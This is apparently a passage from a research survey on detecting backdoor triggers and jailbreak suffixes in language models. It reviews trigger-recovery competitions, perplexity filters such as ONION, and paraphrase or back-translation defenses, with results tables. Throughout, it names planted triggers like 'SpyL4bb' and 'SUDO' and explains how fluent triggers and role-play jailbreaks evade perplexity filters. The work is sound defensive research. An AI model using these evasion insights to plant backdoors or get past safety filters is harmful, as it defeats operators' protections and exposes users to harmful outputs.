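*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that bears on whether anyone given only a poisoned model can tell the planted string from all the others that work. The organizers used RLHF to train five versions of Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and planted a different safety backdoor in each. They poisoned 25% of the data to make sure the backdoors were strong. The triggers included "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Contestants received the models and looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the answers to every question as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

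The competition received 12 valid entries. On four of the five models, no contestant's string did as much harm as the planted one. On the fifth, the planted string "ILoveAppleJuice" scored −5.2, while the winning team's string of word fragments scored a more harmful −7.1 despite sharing no token with the trigger. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only string to beat a planted one, but their leaderboard shows a second on the same model, with −6.0. So the most effective string a search finds may not be the planted one, even when the backdoor is strong.

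Contestants did find some triggers. Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. But the two best entries relied on more than a string's effect on the model. A model represents each token as a vector, and training on poisoned data should move the vectors of the trigger's tokens unusually far. The winning team compared these vectors across the five models and cut the 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. The organizers had also hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka used this hint to fill in missing pieces such as "Global". A defender will rarely have several related models with different backdoors, let alone a hint, and Rando and colleagues say that future methods should do without the extra models.

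The winning team found its −7.1 string with a different method, one close to an ordinary jailbreak search. It noticed that the model often refused in nearly the same words, and used gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely.

An earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, produced the same split for backdoors with fixed outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, each producing one of 100 target texts. Contestants knew the targets and had to find the triggers. The winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, about what random sentences of a similar kind would have scored. Even a search that started from a real trigger could usually find a nearby string that worked better.

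Neither result shows that the other effective strings are jailbreaks that would work without any poisoning, because the contestants' scores came from the poisoned models. Poisoning may itself create new weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of tokens on models with safety backdoors and found many unplanted ones with a high ASR. In one model, the planted phrase ranked only in the middle. They also found their backdoored models much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the trigger drew harmful answers from backdoored models. Sun's claim that only the trigger affects a poisoned model is therefore too simple. Some strings seem to be neither ordinary jailbreaks nor planted triggers, but to work because the model was poisoned.

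Some evidence suggests that planted strings can be told apart by how they behave when altered. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) altered the planted strings and contestants' strings from the 2024 competition and measured the percentage change in each string's harmfulness score. Small alterations changed capital letters or added special characters, while larger ones appended a phrase such as "Be concise". The planted strings' scores changed less on all five models. On the first model, larger alterations changed the planted string's score by 7% and the others' scores by 136% on average. The size of the change separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90 for larger alterations and 0.84 for small ones.

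This fits the argument about how the strings arise. A model trained on a trigger thousands of times may well respond to near misses, while a search only has to find one exact sequence that works. But there were only five planted strings, and the score of one of them changed by 73%. Percentages also make strings with strong scores look more stable. A one-point change is about 8% of a score of −12 but 25% of a score of −4, and most of the planted strings had the strongest scores. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bhasin and colleagues interpret the same test the opposite way. They expect an appended phrase to stop a real trigger from working, so they count a large change as a sign that the string is a trigger.

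A defender with access to the weights can look for other traces. Hughes and colleagues found that GCG never recovered the planted trigger in their models, only generic jailbreaks. They also measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, which requires second derivatives, whereas GCG uses first derivatives. Combining this with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identifies one of the trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model, although an attacker who expects the scan can defeat it. A GCG suffix cannot leave such a trace, because the attacker finds it after training has ended.

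Problems with different origins may still share a mechanism, though. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines triggers that make a model switch languages. It lists the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model's size. The trigger seems to take over components the model already had, and a jailbreak can fairly be described the same way.

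### A defender who sees only the prompt

Those who regard the two threats as one problem can accept nearly all of this and reply that it doesn't help at run time. A company that runs a purchased model has no backdoor-free copy to compare it with. It could send suspicious prompts to an unrelated model from another developer, but a refusal would prove little, because a trigger should fail on that model and so will many jailbreak suffixes, as Zou and colleagues found with Claude.

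The stability test doesn't transfer easily either. Bhasin and colleagues started with a list of candidate strings, whereas a defender receives a whole prompt and doesn't know which part of it, if any, is the attack. Anyone who uses the model through a provider's interface can't use the methods that read weights. Yi and colleagues designed BEAT for this black-box setting. It flags prompts without determining where the attack string came from, which the defender doesn't need to know if the only choice is whether to let a prompt through.

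The origin of the string matters more before and after that decision. An operator can measure how often a filter misses GCG suffixes by generating some and counting the misses. With triggers, the operator can only test guesses, and the attacker may have chosen the real trigger to evade the filter. The appropriate response to a detection also differs. Blocking a suffix stops one of many strings that exploit a weakness the operator presumably knew about, but a confirmed trigger means that someone has tampered with the model, which is a reason to stop using it.

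## Does the attack string look abnormal? Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters automatically check whether a prompt reads like something a person would write, so an operator can use them with access only to the prompt. In practice, their results on jailbreak suffixes and backdoor triggers differ a good deal, largely because of how long the string is and how much text the filter averages over. The filters ignore what a string does to the protected model, so gibberish should otherwise look equally suspicious in either role.

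### Three ways to measure surprise

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if the value exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues used the protected chatbot to compute the perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest value for any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of these through. A safety-trained chatbot should refuse such requests anyway, so the filter is meant to catch only the text an attacker adds to them.

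A windowed filter applies the same calculation to short stretches of the prompt. Jain and colleagues cut each prompt into consecutive chunks of 10 tokens and rejected it if any one chunk was too surprising. Fixed chunks can split an attack string in two, and the ordinary tokens in each chunk then dilute both halves. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, avoided this by moving the window along one token at a time and keeping the highest value:

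$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_{t}\, \exp\left[-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t}^{t+W-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right],$$

where $W$ is the length of the window in tokens.

ONION, the filter from backdoor research, uses a leave-one-out test. GPT-2 computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the full text, then the perplexity without the first word, without the second, and so on. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

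where $p_i$ is the perplexity of the text without that word. A large positive score means that the text reads much more naturally once the word is gone. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the protected model. Qi and colleagues set this threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on clean validation text. Researchers who want to detect attacks instead of cleaning them up can use the largest $f_i$ in a prompt as the score for the whole prompt.

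An example with invented numbers shows where each variant works well. A token's surprise, $-\log p$, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. Suppose every ordinary token has a surprise of 3 nats, a probability of about 1 in 20. An adversarial suffix has 20 tokens with a surprise of 9 nats each (1 in 8,100), and a backdoor trigger is a single token with a surprise of 12 nats (1 in 163,000). Each prompt has 220 tokens, including any attack string.

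| Illustration | No attack | 20-token suffix | One-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 3.00 nats | 3.55 nats | 3.04 nats |
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 20.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 |
| Highest average in a 10-token window | 3.0 nats | 9.0 nats | 3.9 nats |
| Perplexity of that window | 20 | 8,100 | 49 |
| Largest fall in perplexity from removing one token | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

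The trigger barely raises the whole-prompt average, although it is the least probable token in the example. The suffix raises the average more, but many ordinary prompts would also have a perplexity of 35. A 10-token window fits entirely inside the suffix, so no ordinary tokens lower the average and the perplexity jumps to 8,100. The trigger shares its window with nine ordinary tokens, so that window averages only 3.9 nats. Token probabilities vary more in real text than in this example, and an ordinary stretch containing a surname or a part number could easily average as much.

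Leave-one-out works better for the trigger. Removing the trigger's single token brings the perplexity from 20.9 back to 20.1, undoing the whole increase, while removing any other token does not lower it. Because the test compares the prompt with the same prompt minus one token, oddities elsewhere largely cancel out. Removing one token of the suffix undoes only about 6% of the increase, because the other 19 remain.

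ONION's score also depends on the length of the text. If the same trigger appears in a 20-token film review, removing it lowers the perplexity from 31.5 to 20.1, which gives a score of 11.4 instead of 0.84. A threshold tuned on short reviews could miss the same word in a long chat prompt.

### Catching suffixes without blocking users

Perplexity filters easily caught GCG's suffixes in 2023. Jain and colleagues tested both of their filters with five open chatbots. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacked prompts on one chatbot and none on the others, and the windowed filter missed none. The whole-prompt filter probably did so well because the requests were short, so 20 tokens of gibberish made up a large part of each prompt.

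The filters also blocked legitimate prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which chatbot computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered discarding about one in ten legitimate prompts untenable. They thought it more promising to pass flagged prompts to other defenses or use the flags to identify malicious users.

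To see which ordinary prompts a perplexity filter might wrongly flag, Alon and Kamfonas compared 1,407 prompts generated with GCG with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the GCG prompts. Many of these were single words or short phrases from a conversation, especially ones with foreign words, code, mathematics, misspellings or unusual symbols. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which misspelling "This film is good" as "This film is goodd" raises its perplexity under GPT-2 from 137 to 1,045. That is just above 1,000, the best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found.

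To address this, they trained a classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. Length helps because a suffix attack contains a complete request plus the suffix, which makes it fairly long, while many of the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity are very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It scored 94.2% on a measure that counts missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for the best simple threshold.

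This classifier may not help detect backdoor triggers, and could even make detection worse. It learned that short prompts with high perplexity are usually harmless, and a short request containing the trigger "cf" is such a prompt. The experiments didn't test this case, but the classifier relies on suffix attacks being long, and backdoor attacks don't have to be.

A more recent test suggests that false alarms need not be as frequent as in 2023. Mura and colleagues used a separate Llama-3 model to compute perplexity in a sliding 10-token window, with the threshold set to flag only 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The filter reliably detected suffix attacks and caught some attacks that use long, mostly fluent templates, because the window can detect a strange passage that an average over the whole prompt would hide. The harmless prompts came from three public datasets, so a service that receives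 a lot of code or mathematics might see more false alarms at the same threshold.

Perplexity is a good signal for detecting suffixes that an attacker has not optimized against the filter. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from ordinary prompts.

### Trigger words in text classifiers

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on classifiers for film reviews, offensive language and news topics. Four of the five backdoor attacks used single words as triggers, and the fifth used a fixed sentence. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by only about one point.

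ONION helped almost entirely by deleting the trigger. In one experiment with 912 triggered film reviews, it deleted the trigger from 690, and the ASR on these fell to 18%. Some of that 18% is probably ordinary error, since an unpoisoned classifier also mislabels some reviews. ONION missed the trigger in the other 222 reviews, and the attack succeeded on all of them, even when ONION had deleted several other words.

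ONION also deletes words that belong in the text, about 0.6 per film review in this experiment. In a review containing the phrase "frowns on mn more than a few faces", ONION removed the trigger "mn" but also the harmless word "screen" from earlier in the sentence. The classifier could still identify the reviewer's opinion. Such deletions are riskier for a chatbot, because a question about a medicine or a contract may depend on the one unusual name that ONION deletes. The small loss of accuracy on classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how much the same deletions would affect a chatbot's users.

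On film reviews classified by BERT, an older language model, ONION reduced the ASR of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 38%, but that of the sentence trigger only to 76%. If ONION removes "watched" from "I watched this 3D movie", the remaining words make less sense, so the deletion may raise the perplexity instead of lowering it. ONION never tests the effect of removing the whole sentence.

ONION was also less effective against rare triggers when they were repeated. Qi and colleagues inserted one trigger word into each film review, three into each text in the offensive-language task and five into each news article. With one word, ONION did about as well against rare triggers as against more common ones. With three or five, it lowered the ASR of rare triggers by only about 47 points on BERT, compared with 76 to 87 points for more common words. A likely explanation is that a single surviving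 rare word was enough to activate the backdoor, so a filter may remove most of the trigger words and still stop few of the attacks.

### Safety backdoors

Yi and colleagues tested ONION on safety backdoors in chatbots when they compared existing tools with their own detector, BEAT. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo to plant each of three triggers. Each training set had 150 examples, 50 of which paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a compliant answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and harmful requests without the trigger, which were paired with safe answers. They also used the five Llama-2 models from the 2024 backdoor competition.

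The attacked inputs were harmful requests from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct datasets with a trigger added. The clean inputs were ordinary chat prompts and harmful requests without a trigger. Yi and colleagues used ONION as a detector. They computed perplexity with GPT-2 and scored each input by the largest drop in perplexity from removing one word. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of attacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate.

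| Trigger | Planted through | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | Fine-tuning | 0.670 (4%) | 0.431 (0%) |
| "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" | Fine-tuning | 0.933 (62%) | 0.967 (87%) |
| A passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | Fine-tuning | 0.952 (71%) | 0.955 (60%) |
| "CalatheaOrnata" | RLHF | 0.929 (70%) | 0.686 (31%) |
| A run of digits and punctuation | RLHF | 0.995 (100%) | 0.985 (96%) |
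| "SpyL4bb" | RLHF | 0.982 (97%) | 0.973 (91%) |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | RLHF | 0.878 (36%) | 0.640 (15%) |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | RLHF | 0.660 (9%) | 0.597 (5%) |

Yi and colleagues planted each of the three fine-tuned triggers in three models, but the table has one row per trigger because ONION's results were identical across the models. ONION runs only GPT-2 and never uses the protected model, so it needs little compute and a defender can use it on any chatbot. For the same reason, testing more backdoored models adds no evidence about ONION unless the triggers or the surrounding requests also change.

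The five competition backdoors all came from poisoned RLHF data, but on AdvBench ONION caught every attack with one trigger and only 9% with another. It did best on the trigger that was a run of punctuation and on "SpyL4bb", a misspelling that contains a digit. Two triggers made of ordinary English words without spaces, "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", were much harder to detect. Someone planting a backdoor can choose a more natural trigger like these to evade a perplexity filter.

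Detection also depends on the request that contains the trigger. "SUDO" scored 0.67 in AdvBench requests but 0.43, worse than guessing, in MaliciousInstruct requests. ONION's detection score depends on the strangest word in a prompt, so a trigger helps expose the attack only if it stands out more than the strange words in clean prompts. An ordinary chat message about a software package or a foreign town may contain a word to which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability than "SUDO".

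ONION detected the Shakespeare passage in MaliciousInstruct requests with an AUROC of 0.955, but still missed 40% of these attacks at the 5% false alarm rate. Yi and colleagues also tried a grammatical pattern as the trigger, and ONION's AUROC was 0.758. This trigger has no inserted word for ONION to find, so any signal must come from awkward phrasing in the rewritten request.

### When the attack looks more normal than ordinary text

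Lin and colleagues tested ONION using a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, to compute perplexity. Their backdoors made a chatbot apologize instead of answering when a prompt contained the trigger. For the trigger "cf", ONION's AUROC was 0.60 on film-review prompts, 0.71 on open-ended questions and 0.58 on text-message prompts. For "I watched 3D movies", it was 0.32, 0.41 and 0.29, which means ONION tended to rate prompts with this natural phrase as less suspicious than prompts without it.

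The length effect is a plausible explanation. Take a 20-token text whose strangest word has a surprisal of 9 nats, while every other token has 3. Removing the strange word lowers the perplexity by 7.0. If an attacker inserts four more tokens of 3 nats each, removing the same word lowers the perplexity by only 5.7, because the word now accounts for a smaller share of the text. Besides escaping the filter, the inserted phrase makes the rest of the prompt look more normal.

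ONION did even worse on a collection of jailbreak prompts, where Lin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.19. Many jailbreaks are long, fluent stories or sets of instructions, so length may be lowering the scores here as well. Flagging low scores instead would catch more of these prompts, but it would also flag long, well-written prompts from ordinary users. The change would make the detector worse at catching the trigger "cf", for which high scores are the better sign of an attack.

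In a separate test, Lin and colleagues put "cf" into school mathematics problems and added an instruction to refuse any question that contained it. ONION's AUROC was 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and 0.83 with a 70-billion-parameter one. This was prompt injection rather than a planted backdoor, but ONION works the same way on both. The tidy wording of the problems may have made "cf" easier to spot than it was among text messages, which contain many odd abbreviations.

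### Fluent jailbreaks and fluent triggers

Perplexity filters have failed against readable jailbreaks from the start. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier that caught nearly all GCG prompts but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar difference for attacks hidden in emails that a model retrieves. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text.

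Perplexity filters did worse in the newest test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play scenarios and invented personas. It tested a windowed perplexity filter on them at five thresholds with six recent open models, and the filter detected no attacks in the resulting 3,000 records. The jailbreaks had lower perplexity than benign text. The records cover only 100 distinct prompts, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the result was the same in all of them.

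The average ASR in that study was 13.3% without a defense and 11.5% with the perplexity filter. The filter flagged no prompts, so the difference presumably reflects variation between runs. ASR varied far more between models. Without any added defense, four of the six refused every prompt, while one complied with 56 of the 100.

Pratap and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption that the attack consists of statistically unusual text. A role-play jailbreak contains no such text, and some automated attacks don't either. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) and *LatentBreak* both report jailbreaks whose perplexity overlaps with that of normal prompts. Some planted triggers also overlap with normal text, as the results for "I watched 3D movies" show.

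Perplexity filters therefore miss both backdoor triggers that are ordinary sentences and jailbreaks that read like ordinary stories. They also raise the same false alarms for both threats, because false alarms depend on the users' prompts and not on how the attacker gained influence over the model. For example, a legitimate question full of code looks abnormal whether the operator is worried about jailbreak suffixes or backdoor triggers.

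A windowed perplexity filter that reliably catches 20 tokens of gibberish can miss a short, strange trigger, which a leave-one-out filter may find. An operator could run both, but if each blocked a different 5% of legitimate prompts, together they would block 10%. A fluent trigger such as "I watched 3D movies" would probably still get through.

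## Does rewriting remove the string? Paraphrasing and back-translation

A paraphrase defense rewords every prompt, so unlike a perplexity filter, it doesn't need to detect whether a prompt looks odd. It succeeds if the rewording preserves the request but removes the attack string.

### Cleaning the prompt or comparing the answers

Let $R$ be a rewriter, $x$ a prompt and $f$ the protected model. An operator who wants to clean prompts gives the model $R(x)$ in place of $x$. An operator who wants to detect attacks runs the model on both versions and scores the prompt by how much the answers differ:

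$$s(x) = d\big(f(x),\, f(R(x))\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference in meaning. A high score suggests that the original prompt contained something that rewriting took away.

Both uses assume that the rewriter keeps the request and drops the string. Cleaning also assumes that the model behaves well once the string is gone, which for a chatbot means that it refuses the plain harmful request. Suppose an attack succeeds at rate $a$ when the string is present, the attacker gets the same output at rate $b$ without it, and a share $k$ of the strings survives rewriting. The ASR after cleaning is then roughly

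$$k\,a + (1-k)\,b.$$

Even a rewriter that removes every string can only bring the ASR down to $b$, unless it also changes the request.

Detection also depends on the answers to clean prompts staying much the same after rewriting, but it lets the model answer the original prompt if that prompt passes. Cleaning changes every prompt, so any loss of detail affects all users.

### Adversarial suffixes

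Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite prompts, with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences" and a limit of 100 tokens. The table shows the share of harmful requests that three chatbots complied with.

| Chatbot | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

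Practically no suffixes survived on Vicuna and about 3% did on Guanaco, according to the formula above. Guanaco still complied with a third of the requests, but it would have done so without any attack. Alpaca complied with or without the suffix, so its results are almost no evidence of whether paraphrasing removed it.

With paraphrasing, Alpaca's attack success rate fell slightly below its rate without a suffix because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. An attack therefore has to get past the safety training of two models, although an attacker can also target the paraphraser. Paraphrasing may also help by making it explicit that a request is illegal. In one example, GPT-3.5 turned a request for a plan to hack into a network and steal information into a request for a strategy to "illegally obtain confidential data", which is probably easier for a model to refuse.

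Paraphrasing also made the chatbots less useful. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the loss would be larger for prompts that contain worked examples. Partly for this reason, they would paraphrase only flagged prompts, so that a false alarm leads to a somewhat worse answer instead of a rejection.

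These results are from 2023 and concern small chatbots. A current rewriter would probably keep more of the request, and a current chatbot is more likely to refuse it once the suffix is gone. Both changes should help against gibberish suffixes but may not help against role-play jailbreaks, which Jain and colleagues did not test paraphrasing on.

### Trigger words and poisoned translators

Back-translation removed a two-letter trigger less reliably than GPT-3.5 removed a 20-token suffix. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports tests of a defense that translated each input to a BERT classifier into French and back. The trigger was a single rare token, "cf" in two tasks and "cbfbfbfbcb" in spam detection, where "cf" was not rare enough.

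| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 42% | 95% | 87% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100% | 22% | 84% | 81% |
| Spam | 100% | 22% | 99% | 96% |

Some of the remaining attack successes are ordinary classifier errors. After back-translation, the classifier mislabeled 13.5% of clean film reviews. If it also mislabeled 13.5% of the attacked reviews that had lost their trigger, about a third of the triggers must have survived. A translation system may copy a token it doesn't recognize, and "cf." is an abbreviation in both English and French.

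The experiment also included a crude baseline that replaced half of the tokens at random with plausible words predicted by BERT. This lowered the ASR on film reviews to 56%, about what one would expect from removing a one-token trigger half the time. Back-translation lowered the ASR further and reduced accuracy less.

The way the attacker planted the trigger made almost no difference. After back-translation, the ASR on film reviews was 42% whether the poisoned training reviews were falsely labeled, correctly labeled, or correctly labeled but altered to confuse a classifier. This supports Jiang and colleagues' argument that rewriting doesn't require knowing how the weights changed, at least when the string stays the same.

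Back-translating the training data as well lowered the ASR further, to 35% on film reviews and 11% on sentence pairs. Someone who buys a finished model cannot do this. According to the study, a faithful paraphraser also may not exist for languages with little training data.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, studied models that produce text instead of labels. They poisoned English-to-German translation systems so that a trigger produced a fixed malicious output. The triggers in three of their attacks were inserted words such as "cf", a grammatical pattern, and particular combinations of synonyms. Their fourth attack, called "triggerless", poisoned the training data with ordinary sentences close in meaning to the ones the attacker wants to exploit.

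Sun and colleagues translated inputs into German and back into English before giving them to the poisoned system. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how much the system's output overlapped with the attacker's text. Without a defense, the score was close to 100 for every attack. On the smaller of two datasets, back-translation reduced it to 1.8 for inserted words, 4.4 for the grammatical pattern, 7.0 for the triggerless attack and 25.0 for synonyms. On the larger dataset, all four scores were below 9.

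Cleaning barely reduced translation quality on the systems with word triggers. On the systems with the triggerless backdoor, quality fell from 28.1 to 20.4 on the smaller dataset and from 26.9 to 22.8 on the larger one. The low overlap with the attacker's text therefore makes the defense look better at restoring normal translation than it was.

### One rewriter against adversarial examples and backdoors

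Jiang and colleagues tested the same rewriting defense on both kinds of attack that their shared formula covers. They had GPT-4o paraphrase, summarize and back-translate each text. A classifier then labeled all three versions, and the majority label became the final one. If all three labels differed, they used the summary's label, because summaries had worked best when used alone.

The experiment protected BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, both trained to classify film reviews and news articles. It included no chat models or jailbreak prompts. Against a classifier, an attack that leaves the weights unchanged is an adversarial example. The experiment therefore tests the theory that a rewriter can undo changes to the input whether or not someone has changed the weights, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request after the rewrite.

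The first table shows accuracy on adversarial examples. ATINTER is an earlier defense that also rewrites suspicious inputs.

| Attack | What it changes | Film reviews: none / ATINTER / GPT-4o vote | News: none / ATINTER / GPT-4o vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 16% / 26% / 90% | 33% / 44% / 87% |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 27% / 42% / 89% | 43% / 65% / 88% |
| PWWS | Words, to synonyms | 12% / 25% / 82% | 42% / 64% / 90% |
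| TextFooler | Words, to synonyms | 5% / 24% / 79% | 17% / 74% / 86% |

Without an attack, the classifiers were 92% and 95% accurate, so the GPT-4o vote recovered most of the lost accuracy. On film reviews, it did better against misspellings than against synonyms. A misspelling has an obvious correction, but a badly chosen synonym is still a real word, and a rewriter that hasn't seen the original may keep the distorted meaning. ATINTER did much worse on film reviews, which shows how much the choice of rewriter matters.

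The second table gives the ASR for backdoors, with ONION and the perturbation detectors RAP and STRIP for comparison.

| Trigger | No defense | ONION | RAP | STRIP | GPT-4o vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Film reviews, BERT* | | | | | |
| "cf" | 100% | 19% | 92% | 95% | 12% |
| "I watch this 3D movie" | 100% | 95% | 44% | 96% | 14% |
| Poetic style | 79% | 82% | 46% | 80% | 23% |
| Grammatical pattern | 87% | 93% | 31% | 85% | 44% |
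| *News, RoBERTa* | | | | | |
| "cf" | 99% | 12% | 35% | 94% | 9% |
| "I watch this 3D movie" | 100% | 72% | 10% | 97% | 2% |
| Poetic style | 92% | 82% | 26% | 75% | 50% |
| Grammatical pattern | 100% | 97% | 25% | 93% | 3% |

ONION worked well only against the single-word trigger, as its design would suggest. STRIP barely worked against any trigger. On news, RAP had a low ASR, but accuracy on clean articles fell to between 16% and 26%, when guessing among the four topics would give 25%. RAP probably rejected or disrupted most clean articles too, which would make its low ASR useless. On film reviews, RAP beat the vote only on the grammatical-pattern trigger, where it did not reduce accuracy.

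The GPT-4o vote lowered the ASR for "cf" on film reviews to 12%, whereas back-translation through French left it at 42% in the earlier study. Both experiments used BERT, so a better rewriter is a likely reason for the difference, though voting over three versions may also have helped.

With the vote, the backdoored classifiers were one to four points more accurate on clean film reviews and four to five points less accurate on clean news articles. These differences are small enough to treat with caution. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 277 texts, in which case one point would be about three texts.

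The defense can also run without GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 10,000 sentences from the internet and trained three copies of the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate its paraphrases, summaries and back-translations. With a vote over these three models, the ASR for "cf" on film reviews was 13%, almost the same as with GPT-4o. For the poetic style, it was 35% on reviews and 65% on news, compared with 23% and 50% with GPT-4o. Recognizing and removing a style seems to need a more capable rewriter than dropping a stray word does.

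### How much of the remaining ASR is the backdoor?

The grammatical pattern may look like the hardest trigger to remove from film reviews because it fools even unpoisoned classifiers. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the pattern alone fooled these classifiers on 25–48% of film reviews but only 4–6% of news articles. Half of the successful attacks on film reviews still succeeded after rewriting. The ASRs that remained after the GPT-4o vote, 44% on film reviews and 3% for the same kind of trigger on news, are similar to the rates for unpoisoned classifiers.

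So GPT-4o may have removed the pattern in most cases but been unable to repair reviews whose meaning the attack had already damaged. If the attack turns a short negative review into something vague or positive, a faithful rewriter preserves the wrong opinion. This would make $b$ high in the formula, not $k$. Shen and colleagues used their own classifiers and rewritten texts, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is correct. Running a clean classifier on the rewritten texts from Jiang and colleagues' experiment would show that.

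The same control casts doubt on how much of the ASR on poetic film reviews came from the backdoor. The ASR before any defense was 79%, and the unpoisoned classifiers of Shen and colleagues mislabeled 79–85% of film reviews rewritten in a new style. Much of the drop to 23% may therefore come from correcting errors that the style would cause even without poisoning. That would still be a success for the rewriter, but it wouldn't show that rewriting can remove a planted style.

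### What a faithful rewrite preserves

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text, so a trigger that consists of meaning should survive a good one. "I watch this 3D movie" is a borderline case. Jiang and colleagues tell GPT-4o in their paraphrasing prompt not to omit any information, and a faithful paraphrase would still mention having seen the film in 3D. The trigger mostly failed anyway, presumably because the classifier had learned the exact wording and not the fact. If a backdoor responds to a whole topic, as the one in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* does to AI, paraphrasing can't remove the trigger without changing what the user asked about.

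Style can survive because a good translation normally keeps the tone of the original, so a poem translated into French and back usually still reads like a poem. Jiang and colleagues addressed this by telling GPT-4o to remove "distinctive writing styles, rhetorical embellishments, or complex syntactic structures". That instruction covers the two families of trigger that are hardest to remove, so their results show how well rewriting works when the defender already has a good idea of what to look for, but half of the poetic news articles still got the attacker's label. Jain and colleagues used a bare instruction, which didn't direct the paraphraser to flatten the style.

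Grammatical triggers survive for a similar reason. Clause order often carries part of a sentence's logic, and a condition that comes first in English can also come first in French or German. Jiang and colleagues found that back-translation struggled with grammatical triggers in longer texts. Summarizing is more likely to break such a pattern because it rebuilds the sentence around its main point, but it also discards details that a chatbot user may need.

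Jailbreaks differ in the same way. A gibberish suffix has no meaning for a rewriter to keep. But if a jailbreak asks for dangerous instructions as part of a scene between two fictional chemists, a faithful paraphrase keeps both the scene and the request. A summary might keep only the request, which a safety-trained model would be more likely to refuse.

An attacker who plants a backdoor can exploit these limits. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues report that triggers based on meaning survived round-trip translation through three languages, and that the simpler triggers used for comparison also resisted it. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 95%, and both paraphrasing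 and randomly dropping words made ordinary answers considerably worse.

### Detecting an attack by the changed answer

Sun and colleagues also used rewriting for detection. They gave the model an input and its paraphrase and compared the two outputs with BERTScore, which uses BERT's word representations to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. They poisoned a dialogue model to give offensive replies, as well as the translation systems. The table shows the share of attacks caught and, after the slash, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

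| Attack | Translation, smaller dataset | Translation, larger dataset | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 97% / 4% | 98% / 3% | 93% / 18% |
| Grammatical pattern | 92% / 6% | 95% / 5% | 83% / 15% |
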